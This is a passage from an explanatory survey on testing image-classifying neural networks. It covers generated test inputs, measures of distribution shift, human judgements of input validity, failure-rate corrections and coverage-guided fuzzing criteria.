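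Covering arrays also work for ordinary corruptions. Three corruptions, each at five levels, give 125 combinations, but an array that covers every pair of levels from different corruptions may need as few as 25 tests. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that such methods are designed for diversity and coverage and do not predict how combined corruptions will affect a model.

### Moving back towards typical images

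A tester can also move latent vectors the other way. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied truncation, a standard setting in GANs that pulls each latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

A ψ of 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and a ψ of 0.6 moves it to 60 percent of its original distance from the average. Lower values usually give more realistic but less varied images.

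Merabishvili and colleagues combined truncation with the test generator Mimicry. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes Mimicry as mixing the latent vector of one image with a vector from the class that the network ranks second. For each setting, they collected 25 cases in which the mixing changed the network's label, and two assessors judged whether the image was still a valid example of its original class. On MNIST, the assessors accepted 11 of the 25 images made without truncation, 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they accepted 13, 17 and 16. The accepted MNIST images also became more alike, as the average perceptual distance between pairs fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6.

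An adaptive version lowered ψ for each seed only until that seed gave a usable image. On MNIST it produced 15 valid failures from 161 seeds, whereas the fixed setting of 0.6 produced 20 from 455. With 25 images per setting, the difference between 20 and 17 could easily be chance, though the improvement over no truncation is larger. The study's "fault rate" of 4.39 percent for ψ = 0.6 is the 20 valid failures divided by the 455 seeds, so it measures how productive the search was rather than how often the network fails.

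More typical images can still cause failures. In one example from the study, lowering ψ to 0.55 turned a shape that people had rejected into a recognisable digit. The network had given the original shape the expected label but misclassified the new image.

### Maps of human-readable features

The dimensions of a latent space rarely have obvious names, so a tester may learn that a region causes failures without learning what its images have in common. In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) let people choose the features first. Three assessors examined MNIST digits and chose boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation. The researchers then looked for a calculation that matched the human ratings of each feature. The number of light pixels correlated with boldness at 0.67, and the total length of the gaps between strokes correlated with discontinuity at 0.90. The best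 measure of smoothness reached only 0.05, so they dropped that feature.

DeepHyperion then fills a map whose two axes are a pair of features, each divided into up to 25 intervals. It uses the MAP-Elites algorithm, from *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), which keeps the best solution found for each cell of the map. Here the "best" digit is the one closest to being misclassified, or most confidently misclassified. The program picks a filled cell at random and slightly bends the curves that make up its digit. It then measures the new digit's features to find its cell, and stores the digit there if the cell is empty or holds a digit further from a failure.

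Zohdinasab and colleagues started from 900 images of the digit 5 and tested a classifier with 99.8 percent accuracy. In one-hour runs, DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 map cells for every pair of features. With rotation and boldness as the axes, it produced about 7,300 failing images per run, while DLFuzz, a tool that alters pixels, produced 111. DeepHyperion bends a digit by moving the points that define its curves. These points only had to stay inside the image, so a 5 could gradually turn into a 6.

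The map also gives each cell's failure rate, which is the number of failing images divided by the number of images the search generated there. Zohdinasab and colleagues treat a combination of features as failure-prone only if the rate is above 80 percent and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 65 percent. A cell with 90 failures out of 100 therefore qualifies, but one with 9 out of 10 does not because the smaller sample makes the interval too wide. A developer can use the map to see that, for example, thin, strongly tilted digits are failure-prone.

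Such a map can only show features someone has chosen to measure, and MAP-Elites cannot add new kinds of cells during a search. Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN with a later version of DeepHyperion on the same digit features. CIT4DNN's combined set of common and rare digits filled more cells, even though the method had no information about those features. CIT4DNN took less than two minutes, while DeepHyperion ran for an hour.

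### Changing the settings of a simulator

For a self-driving car, the tester can change the scene in a simulator, which then produces the camera images. Zohdinasab and colleagues also applied DeepHyperion to a lane-keeping network in the driving simulator BeamNG. The network had learned to steer from recordings of the simulator's autopilot driving on 30 random roads. Each test road was a smooth curve through a series of points, initially 25 metres apart, and the search moved these points to create new bends. It discarded roads that crossed themselves or left a fixed area.

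The simulator acts as the oracle, counting a run as a failure when the centre of the car leaves its lane. Nobody has to label individual images or assume that the right steering angle has stayed the same. A sharper bend requires a different angle, and the simulator computes the car's resulting path. Altering single camera frames, as DLFuzz does, cannot change the shape of the road.

The drawback is that each simulated drive takes several minutes. In ten-hour runs, DeepHyperion found an average of 140 to 213 failures, depending on the features, while DeepJanus, an earlier search tool, found about 5. Simulated scenarios can also include weather and lighting, but Zohdinasab and colleagues kept these fixed at a clear day without fog. Their results therefore concern only road shape, and how well such failures carry over to real roads is a separate question.

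### Measuring the size of a shift

Testers have to measure separately how far the new inputs lie from the training data, because a severity level, a step size or the radius of a bend describes only how they made those inputs.

One way to measure the shift is to score each input with a generative model trained on the old data. Some models assign an image a probability density p(x), and −log p(x) is higher for less likely images. A VAE can instead give a reconstruction error, the squared difference between an image and the decoder's attempt to rebuild it, which is often larger for images unlike the training data. Dola (2023), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, used a VAE and the density model PixelCNN++ to identify invalid images generated by DeepXplore and similar tools. Both kinds of score can mislead. A plain grey square may be easy to rebuild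 because it contains no detail, and an unusual but readable digit may get a high score.

Another way to measure the shift is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. The tester mixes equal numbers of both, trains the classifier on one part of the mixture and measures its accuracy on the rest. An accuracy near 50 percent means it found no difference, and on 1,000 held-out images, 52 percent could easily be luck. The best possible accuracy is ½ + ½D, where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. An accuracy of 80 percent therefore indicates D is at least about 0.6. The method is sensitive, but it measures how detectable a shift is, not how much it matters. Noise too faint for a person to notice may push the accuracy close to 100 percent, and much stronger noise could raise it only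 slightly further.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the two datasets without training a classifier. It needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is k(a, b) = e^(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. With x and x′ drawn independently from the old data, and y and y′ from the new:

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y)

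If the distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. The name MMD comes from an equivalent definition, the largest gap that any function from a certain family can produce between the means of the two datasets.

Suppose each image is reduced to its brightness, which is 0 for every old image and d for every new one. Then MMD² = 2 − 2e^(−d²/2σ²). With σ = 1, this is 0.24 for d = 0.5, 0.79 for d = 1 and 1.98 for d = 3, close to the maximum of 2. With σ = 10, d = 1 gives only 0.01. An MMD value therefore means little unless the tester also states the kernel and the features. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the internal values of a trained network, which gives different results from comparing raw pixels. Dola and colleagues used FID to choose their VAEs, but noted that a single number cannot distinguish a lack of variety from other defects.

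### Strength, shift and failure curves

Level 3 blur and level 3 noise in ImageNet-C are not necessarily equally large shifts. How much a blur changes a photograph depends heavily on the photograph. For example, a simple blur might replace each pixel in a row with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This changes nothing in a clear sky where every pixel is 100. In fine stripes that alternate between 50 and 200, it changes every pixel by 100, turning each 50 into 150 and each 200 into 100. Noise that adds or subtracts 20 at each pixel changes both pictures by the same amount.

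Matching the average change in pixel values would not make blur and noise equivalent shifts, because blur removes fine detail and noise adds it. A network that relies on texture may fail on one and not the other. A VAE that produces smooth images may rebuild a blurred photograph well and a noisy one badly, even if people find the noisy one easier to recognise. Dividing by AlexNet's errors does not make the shifts equivalent either, because it adjusts only for how difficult each corruption was for one network.

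For these reasons, a separate curve of failure rate against strength for each corruption is more informative than one average. Suppose that network B gets 40, 44, 49, 54 and 58 percent wrong at the five levels of fog in the earlier example. These add up to 245, the same as for network A, so both have a corruption error of 70 percent. But network A is much better in light fog (25 against 40 percent wrong) and much worse in dense fog (80 against 58), a difference that the average hides. Which network is preferable depends on how often each density of fog occurs in use.

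A curve also makes it harder to report only a strength that gives a convenient result. Maryam and colleagues' results for the MNIST VAE were 4 percent with one step size and 100 percent with the other. These are two points on a steep curve, and either alone would give a misleading picture of the classifier. The curve should include the failure rate on unaltered inputs to show how much the shift added. Results at the highest strengths need the most caution, because the strongest changes also produce the most meaningless images.

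## What human judges say about generated inputs

A generated image can be an unfair test of a network for two reasons. It may be an invalid input, meaning that it no longer belongs to the task, like a digit reduced to a grey smear. Or it may still be a valid digit, but the mutation has changed its correct label, as when the loop of a 9 opens and the digit looks like a 4.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define an input as valid if a human expert can confidently assign it one of the task's labels. A photograph of a car is invalid for an animal classifier. Validity differs from realism, since a crudely edited photograph of a dog may look artificial but still plainly show a dog. Asking people about every image is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the check.

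### An automated check on three tools

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, built their check from a variational autoencoder (VAE):

1. Train the VAE on the same images as the network under test.
2. Run it on real images of the task and on images of something else, and calculate for each how probable the original is given the VAE's reconstruction. For handwritten digits, the other images were photographs of clothing.
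3. Choose the cut-off that best separates the two sets.
4. Rate a generated image invalid if its probability falls below the cut-off.

The check separated the two sets well, with error rates under 2 percent for the MNIST digits and under 7 percent for the SVHN house numbers. But telling a digit from a shoe is easy, and most generated images are altered digits that lie between the two sets.

Dola and colleagues applied the check to images made for eight networks by DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, a tool that works out which inputs would activate particular neurons. On average, the check rated 42 percent of the inputs invalid, but the rate varied widely. All of DeepConcolic's inputs failed. On MNIST, more than 90 percent of DeepXplore's inputs failed when it covered part of the digit with a patch, but fewer than 1 percent did when it blacked out small squares.

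Invalid inputs also raised the measured coverage. In one example, 100 valid inputs from DeepXplore activated 36 of a small network's 52 neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones brought the total to 42. In 72 percent of comparisons across all the networks, tools and coverage measures, the invalid inputs covered at least as much as the valid ones. A fuzzer that keeps every input that raises coverage may therefore fill its pool with invalid images.

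The 42 percent depends heavily on the VAE. When Dola and colleagues repeated the check with another generative model, PixelCNN++, it rejected every MNIST image from DLFuzz. The VAE had rejected fewer than half of them for three of the four networks and almost none for the other. No one had looked at the images to judge which model was right.

### What people accepted

Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge images from five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter values inside a generative model, and DeepJanus bends the curves that make up a digit. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all meant to show a 5. Every tool except DeepJanus also produced 20 misclassified ImageNet images of pizza.

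Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 assessors through a crowdsourcing site. Two assessors looked at each image and either named its class or said it did not belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella discarded images when the two assessors disagreed about validity, and excluded anyone who failed a trivial check question.

They also ran two automated validators, the VAE check from the 2021 study, which they call DAIV, and SelfOracle. SelfOracle also uses a VAE but sets its cut-off from the training images alone, here so that it would reject only about one ordinary image in 10,000. The table gives the percentage of images that each validator and the assessors accepted as valid. The last column gives the percentage of human-accepted images that still showed a 5.

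| Dataset | Tool | DAIV | SelfOracle | Assessors | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35 | 35 | 81 | 92 |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37 | 85 | 100 | 99 |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 97 | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90 | 100 | 99 | 54 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51 | 99 | 77 | 79 |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 96 | 50 |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 100 | 100 | 90 | 9 |
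| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99 | 100 | 81 | 46 |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0 | 1 | 61 | 9 |

The validators accepted 84 percent of the images on average, whereas the earlier finding was that 42 percent were invalid. The figures differ mostly because they cover different tools and datasets. The 2022 study left out DeepConcolic, whose inputs had all failed validation, and added generative tools, whose images a VAE readily accepts. It also added ImageNet, where both validators accepted all 80 images. The 84 percent matches an average that weights each dataset equally, in which those 80 images count for a third. SelfOracle's lenient cut-off raised the figure further.

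The two studies do not contradict each other where they overlap. In the second study, DAIV rejected 65 percent of the MNIST images from DeepXplore and 63 percent of those from DLFuzz, both above the 2021 average.

The assessors disagreed with DAIV about those images, accepting 81 percent of DeepXplore's and all of DLFuzz's. MNIST digits have a completely black background, so a little grey noise takes an image outside the training distribution without making the digit harder to read. Of the DeepXplore images, DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 that people accepted and accepted all 18 that people rejected.

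On ImageNet the validators made the opposite mistake. They accepted every image from Sinvad, including some that people saw as a patchwork of textures with no object. The human assessors agreed on ten of the Sinvad images and rejected four of those. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on such varied photographs learns to rebuild almost any texture, whether or not the whole picture makes sense.

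Overall, the validators agreed with the assessors 78 percent of the time, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good match. That is generous, because the assessors accepted most of the images, and a validator that accepted everything would have agreed with them about 88 percent of the time, averaged in the same way. Of the 95 images the assessors rejected, DAIV also rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29.

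The human verdicts also have limits. On SVHN, the two assessors agreed about validity for only 68 to 76 of each tool's 100 images. Both accepted 52 of DeepXplore's 100 images, and its 77 percent is a share of only the 68 on which they agreed. The original house-number photographs are small and often blurred, so some of the disagreement may come from the photographs rather than the tools.

### Valid images with the wrong label

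The last column of the table is more worrying for anyone reporting a failure rate. On SVHN, an average of only about 38 percent of the valid images kept their label across the five tools. The clearest case is Sinvad, which recorded 100 failures. The assessors agreed about the validity of 74 of those images and accepted 67 as house numbers. Only 9 percent of the 67, or about six images, still showed the original 5. In most of the other 61, the network may well have read the new digit correctly.

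Neither validator can catch this defect. A 5 that has turned into a clean 1 is a typical house number, so a check for typical images will accept it.

DLFuzz did much better on MNIST, where nearly all of its 100 recorded failures were valid images that still showed a 5. But its changes are so small that it explores only images very close to existing ones. Riccio and Tonella suggest combining the two approaches by generating new images with a generative model, checking that they are valid, and then using them as seeds for small pixel changes.

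They also cite their own earlier study of DeepJanus, in which failing images were more likely to be invalid when the network under test was good than when it was poor. This makes sense because the search has to distort an image further before a good network gets it wrong. Raw failure rates may therefore understate the stronger network's advantage.

### Newer generators and an industrial test

Better generative models have reduced both defects, at least for photographs. Maryam and colleagues, whose search procedure the previous section described, had 364 people assess the images from their three types of model. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, diffusion models produced up to 80 percent more valid, label-preserving failures than the simpler models. The diffusion model received a text prompt naming the intended class, and the GAN received the class itself. This conditioning helps preserve the label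 but cannot guarantee it.

Industrial testers face the same problem with less familiar images. For *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) worked with SmartInside AI, a company whose software looks for anomalies in images of power grids. Before deploying the software in a new region, the company tests it on photographs with simulated local weather. In one example, it added Canadian snow to a photograph from South Korea. One version was a fair test, another had so much snow that even an expert could not have spotted an anomaly, and a third had snowflakes in places that made no sense.

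The researchers' method, HiL-TV, divides the checking between a person and a simple classifier. The classifier's input is 13 measures of how much an altered image differs from its original, including the VAE's reconstruction error, rather than the images themselves. It is first trained on pairs that people have already labelled as valid or invalid, and then labels each remaining pair for which its confidence is above a chosen threshold. When no remaining pair meets the threshold, a person labels a small random batch, the classifier is retrained on everything labelled so far, and the cycle repeats until every pair has a label.

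HiL-TV, which combines a classifier with a person who judges the doubtful cases, reached an average accuracy of 97 percent on the power-grid images and a public dataset. With the same amount of manual work, it beat two older methods that each rely on a single measure. Adding the person improved average accuracy by 7.5 percent over the classifier alone. The classifier also retrains on its own confident labels, so an early mistake can stay in the training set and influence later decisions.

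### Should errors on unusual inputs count?

Some of the disagreement in this field comes from different uses of the word "invalid". Dola and colleagues use it for images outside the training distribution, while Riccio and Tonella use it for images that people cannot recognise. A recognisable digit on a speckled background can therefore be invalid by Dola's definition but valid by Riccio and Tonella's. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, similarly distinguish shifts that alter the label from shifts that preserve it, and call out-of-distribution detection notoriously ill-defined.

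Researchers also disagree about what a test should measure. Dola and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution inputs reveal little about a network's logic. Ordinary programs usually check their input first and return an error if it is invalid, so engineers can test the check and the main calculation separately. A network has no such check. Training only aims to make it accurate on inputs like its training data, so a wrong answer on other inputs doesn't violate what it was trained to do. Developers would also have to sort through many meaningless failures and might stop using the testing tools.

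The opposing argument concerns how networks perform after deployment. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) argues that performance declines gradually as inputs become less typical, rather than dropping sharply at some boundary, and that even on typical inputs networks fail far more often than is normally acceptable in critical systems. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) adds that performance on the training distribution cannot be used to judge performance outside it, because a network may rely on features that only happened to occur with the right answer in training. SmartInside AI's snow scenes support this argument, because such images may be rare or absent in the training data, but a customer in Canada will see them every winter.

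Each argument is sound for different inputs. The case for exclusion is convincing for a white-out, which has no right answer, but much weaker for a legible image of a snowy power line. Dola and colleagues suggest putting a detector in front of the network to turn away unusual inputs, testing the network only on what the detector lets through, and testing the detector on a wider range. This would partly settle the matter, but the network would then give no answer for the snowy power line, which may be no better for the customer than a wrong answer.

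In *Cats are not fish*, Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) propose separating in-distribution failures from out-of-distribution ones. They compared five out-of-distribution detectors, then used the best to sort the failures that different mutations and coverage measures produced. The study covered 451 experimental configurations, 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. Retraining that took the failures' distribution into account outperformed retraining that ignored it by up to 21.5 percent.

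In a short follow-up, *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, Berend (2021) classed an input as out-of-distribution if its score was more extreme than those of 99 percent of the training data. When neuron coverage guided the search on CIFAR-10, adding this check cut the number of recorded failures from 24,646 to 10,983. With a finer coverage measure, the number fell only from 3,656 to 3,299. The check also removed many inputs that the network had labelled correctly, 62 percent of them in the neuron coverage search.

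Berend then retrained the networks with 10,000 failures added to the original training data and tested them on 2,000 others, which were also fuzzed images. Failures from within the distribution gave 10 percent better accuracy than failures chosen at random. Using only out-of-distribution failures reduced accuracy by 55 percent on average. These results indicate which failures are useful for retraining, but users may still encounter failures that don't help with it.

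### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Sorting by distribution does not separate the inputs a network can handle from those it can't. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make this point about runtime monitors, programs that try to reject a network's unsafe predictions while it is in use. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs it gets right:

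scope of f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. The scope depends on the network, whereas all networks trained on the same data share a training distribution. An unusual input can therefore lie within the scope. In one example, brightening CIFAR-10 photographs lowered a network's accuracy by about 13 percent, but the network still labelled more than 80 percent of them correctly. Typical inputs can also fall outside the scope, as did the 127 of its 50,000 training images that the same network got wrong.

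Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector in 54 scenarios, using the known origin of each image, to measure how many of the network's errors it would catch. Even when the unusual images belonged to classes the network had never learned, so that every answer to them was wrong, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the errors in most cases. It missed more when the unusual images were altered versions of ordinary ones, and it also rejected many correct predictions.

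By the same reasoning, a tester who deletes every out-of-distribution fuzzed image also discards valid inputs that the network gets wrong. Human judgement is a better filter for validity, but it cannot predict a network's errors either. Guérin and colleagues note that images that are difficult for people are not necessarily difficult for a network.

### Correcting a failure rate

Suppose a fuzzer makes 1,000 images and flags 120 as failures, a rate of 12 percent. Human judges look at all 1,000 and reject 250 as invalid, including 90 of the flagged ones. That leaves 30 failures among 750 valid images, so the rate falls to 4 percent. The rate falls so far because the network failed on 36 percent of the invalid images (90 of 250). If the network had failed on 12 percent of them, removing them would not have changed the rate.

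The judges have to see the images that passed as well as those that failed. If they had seen only the 120 flagged images, the tester would know that 30 failures were valid but not how many of all the images were valid. Dividing 30 by the original 1,000 would give 3 percent, which is too low. Riccio and Tonella's percentages have this limitation because every image in their study was a misclassification. The percentages show what share of recorded failures are valid, but they cannot be used by themselves to correct a failure rate.

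The tester can then report typical and unusual images separately, in keeping with Berend and colleagues' approach. For example, the 30 failures might consist of 10 among 600 typical images (1.7 percent) and 20 among 150 unusual but valid ones (13.3 percent). The combined rate of 4 percent would hide a serious weakness if the unusual images resemble those the network will process in use.

Changed labels need a further correction, which can move the failure rate in either direction. Suppose 50 of the 750 valid images now show a different digit, and the fuzzer had flagged 20 of them. The network gave the new, correct digit for 15 of those 20, so those 15 are not failures. The other 30 changed images had passed because the network gave the seed's label, which is now wrong, so they become failures. The number of failures rises from 30 to 30 − 15 + 30 = 45, or 6 percent of the 750 valid images.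 If the tester drops all 50 changed images instead of relabelling them, 10 failures remain among 700 images, or 1.4 percent.

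## Controlled experiments on coverage guidance

A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a mutated input in its pool if the input triggers "new behaviour". Researchers have defined this term in many ways, and the definition determines which inputs the fuzzer builds on. A fuzzer can also run without this guidance, so experiments can test whether coverage helps.

### Ways to measure new behaviour

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage with DeepXplore in 2017. For a set of test inputs and a threshold t, it is:

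NC = (neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one input) / (all neurons)

Consider a toy network that reads an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₄ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

Three images give these outputs:

| Image | Pixels | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
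| B | 0.2, 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues count a neuron as covered when its output is positive, which amounts to t = 0. Image A covers h₁ and h₃, so coverage is 50 percent. Image B covers the other two neurons and brings coverage to 100 percent. No later image can raise it, so the fuzzer adds no more images to its pool. With t = 0.25, images A and B cover only h₁ and h₂ (50 percent), and image C raises coverage to 75 percent.

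K-multisection coverage is a finer measure that divides the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If every neuron in the toy network ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 4, there are 16 sections. The three images reach two sections each for h₁, h₂ and h₃ and one for h₄, so coverage is 7/16, or 44 percent. Related measures count outputs beyond the training range.

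TensorFuzz treats the outputs of a chosen layer as one vector and measures the distance to the nearest vector it has already stored. It keeps the input if that distance exceeds a cut-off. Image C's nearest neighbour is image A, at a distance of √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. TensorFuzz would keep image C with a cut-off of 0.5 but discard it with a cut-off of 1.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compare each input with the training data instead of with earlier tests. They argue that counting neurons conveys little about an individual input. For example, any single image whose outputs all stay within the training range scores exactly 1/k on k-multisection coverage. Their alternative, surprise adequacy, has two versions:

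LSA(x) = −log f(x)
DSA(x) = a / b

In the first formula, f is a smooth probability density fitted to the network's internal values on the training data, so rarer values give a higher score. In the second, a is the distance from the new input's internal values to those of the nearest training example with the same predicted label, and b is the distance from that training example to the nearest one with a different label. The score is a/b, and a higher score suggests the input lies nearer to a boundary between classes.

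Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise scores from 0 to an upper bound U into equal buckets and reports the share of buckets the tests reach. The bound is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising. As Kim and colleagues point out, a traffic sign would get a high surprise score from a classifier of animal photographs but be irrelevant to testing it.

Co-domain coverage requires only the network's outputs. In *Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage*, Gupta, Saha and Rai (2024) build a grid with one row for each of N classes and M columns for equal bands of confidence. With ten bands, a photograph of a ship that the network labels "truck" with a confidence of 0.689 goes in the truck row, in the column for 0.6 to 0.7. Coverage is the number of occupied cells divided by N × M. Their fuzzer, CoDoFuzz, keeps a mutated image if its cell is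 not yet full. Some cells always stay empty because the most likely of ten classes must have a confidence of at least 0.1.

### What coverage is supposed to achieve

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers and identified a shared assumption that tests covering more of a model's behaviour are more likely to uncover errors. Many researchers also treat high coverage as a sign that a model has been thoroughly tested. The two claims need different evidence, because coverage could help a fuzzer find failures even if the final coverage value doesn't indicate how many remain.

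The argument for coverage usually comes from conventional software testing. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019) describes a coverage criterion as a way to divide the possible inputs into classes and test at least one from each. This works if the system behaves similarly on all inputs in a class. But a digit classifier may activate the same neuron for a 7 it classifies correctly and a 7 it classifies as a 1, so one test of that neuron would reveal little about other inputs that activate it.

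A direct test of the first claim would run a guided and an unguided fuzzer with the same seeds, mutations and budget, and repeat the comparison several times. TensorFuzz's comparison with random search had roughly this form, but its clearest result concerned a planted arithmetic fault. Many later experiments compare coverage criteria only with each other, without an unguided run.

### Experiments against neuron coverage

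*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reported that about 25 randomly chosen MNIST images were enough to bring neuron coverage close to 100 percent, though nobody would consider a digit classifier well tested after so few ordinary images. By contrast, Pei and colleagues found that all 10,000 MNIST test images covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in their three digit networks. Differences in threshold and network design probably explain much of the gap. A coverage percentage therefore means little without its threshold, and full coverage at a low threshold is almost no evidence of the quality of the tests.

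Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the effect of deliberately raising coverage. They took existing algorithms that search for small input changes that fool a network, and added a reward for more varied neuron activity. Higher neuron coverage was associated with fewer defects found, less natural images and a more uneven distribution of predicted classes. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers varied the reward directly. However, they tested only one way of raising coverage, and a fuzzer that applies blur and rotation might behave differently.

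The second claim, that high coverage indicates a better-tested model, is also poorly supported. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared coverage with robustness across 100 networks. They found little relationship between the two, and improving coverage did not help make the networks more robust.

Yan and colleagues compared coverage-driven testing with gradient-based methods, which calculate how each pixel should change to increase the network's error. The gradient-based methods found more defects and improved robustness more. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) replicated the experiment and also found coverage-driven methods less effective. But retraining a network with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven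 methods had found. One possible reason was that the coverage-driven tools used kinds of mutation that gradient-based methods cannot. However, retraining still failed to repair the defects when the replication restricted the tools to mutations that gradient-based methods can handle.

The two approaches therefore seem to find different failures. If we compared only the number of failures, the method that found fewer would wrongly look redundant.

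### Newer criteria and their evaluation

One response to these results is that neuron coverage is too crude and a finer measure would work better. In 2023, Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which takes the outputs of a whole layer together and measures how widely they spread, including how neurons vary with one another.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC lacks two basic properties of a coverage measure: adding a test should never reduce coverage, and the order of the tests should not matter. Ordinary variance also lacks the first property. The values 0 and 10 have a variance of 25, but adding a 5 lowers it to 16.7. They also question the evidence for NLC, because the original evaluation assumed a particular ranking of test sets.

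Gupta and colleagues compared eleven criteria, including their own, on six image datasets. Each run started from 1,000 correctly labelled seed images and used the same mutations, with limits that kept the mutated images close to the seeds. A run stopped after 10,000 iterations or six hours, and the researchers repeated each one with five sets of seeds. For some of the criteria, the table gives the average number of misclassified images kept per run.

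| Criterion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 1 | 62 | 286 |
| K-multisection coverage | 50 | 886 | 3,024 |
| Surprise coverage (LSA) | 612 | 1,075 | 3,013 |
| TensorFuzz's distance | 459 | 1,756 | 3,143 |
| NLC | 477 | 1,021 | 2,743 |
| Co-domain coverage | 1,487 | 2,496 | 5,206 |

Fuzzing guided by co-domain coverage kept the most failures on all six datasets. But the runs kept only images that raised coverage, so the table does not show how many failures each fuzzer generated. The MNIST network had 236 neurons, and each image kept under neuron coverage had to activate a new one, so the fuzzer could keep at most 236 images. The co-domain grid had room for about 9,000, excluding cells that can never be filled. The fuzzer guided by neuron coverage therefore kept only one failure largely because it had few targets, and it may have generated and discarded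 many more.

Co-domain coverage also has an advantage unrelated to exploration. To fill the grid, it must keep images across the whole range of confidence, including the low-confidence images on which networks make more of their mistakes. It therefore collects failures efficiently, but the resulting collection contains many difficult images by design.

The criteria differ less on measures other than the number of failing images. Ten classes allow 90 kinds of error, such as reading a 4 as a 9. On MNIST, co-domain coverage kept about 2.4 times as many failures as surprise coverage, but found 57 kinds of error compared with 50 for surprise coverage. On CIFAR-10, TensorFuzz's distance found 84 kinds and co-domain coverage found 83. Retraining also gave similar results. Gupta and colleagues added the images from three criteria to the training data and tested the new networks on randomly fuzzed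 digits. Accuracy rose from 92.2 percent to 98.5 percent with co-domain coverage and 98.3 percent with TensorFuzz's distance.

After eight years of new coverage criteria, the survey by Guo and colleagues still lists the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge. They also call for standardised evaluation and for evidence that methods work across tasks and models.

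### FuzzInsight's 84 configurations

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) combined seven coverage criteria with three strategies for choosing seeds, and tested each combination on four image datasets: MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, German traffic signs and CIFAR-100 photographs, which fall into 100 classes. Each of the 84 configurations ran for 15,000 iterations and started from every test image that the network labelled correctly.

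The seven criteria were neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage (outputs outside the training range), three versions of surprise coverage, and latent space class dispersion (LSCD). LSCD measures how far an image's internal values are from the average for its class. With LSCD, the fuzzer keeps a mutated image if its values are farther from that average than its parent's were.

After each run, the researchers measured the failing images with all of the criteria, including those that had not guided the search. Most results were similar whichever criterion had guided the fuzzer. On CIFAR-100, the failing images covered between 62.4 and 66.2 percent of neurons, compared with 44.9 percent for the ordinary test images. Some other measures varied more, such as boundary coverage on SVHN, which ranged from 28 to 40 percent.

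Guiding the fuzzer by neuron coverage did not produce the highest neuron coverage on any of the four datasets. On CIFAR-100, it reached 63.1 percent, whereas guidance by LSCD reached 66.2 percent. One explanation is that fog, blur and contrast changes push the network into unusual states regardless of which inputs the fuzzer keeps. The experiment cannot confirm this because all 84 configurations used some form of guidance, leaving no unguided run for comparison.

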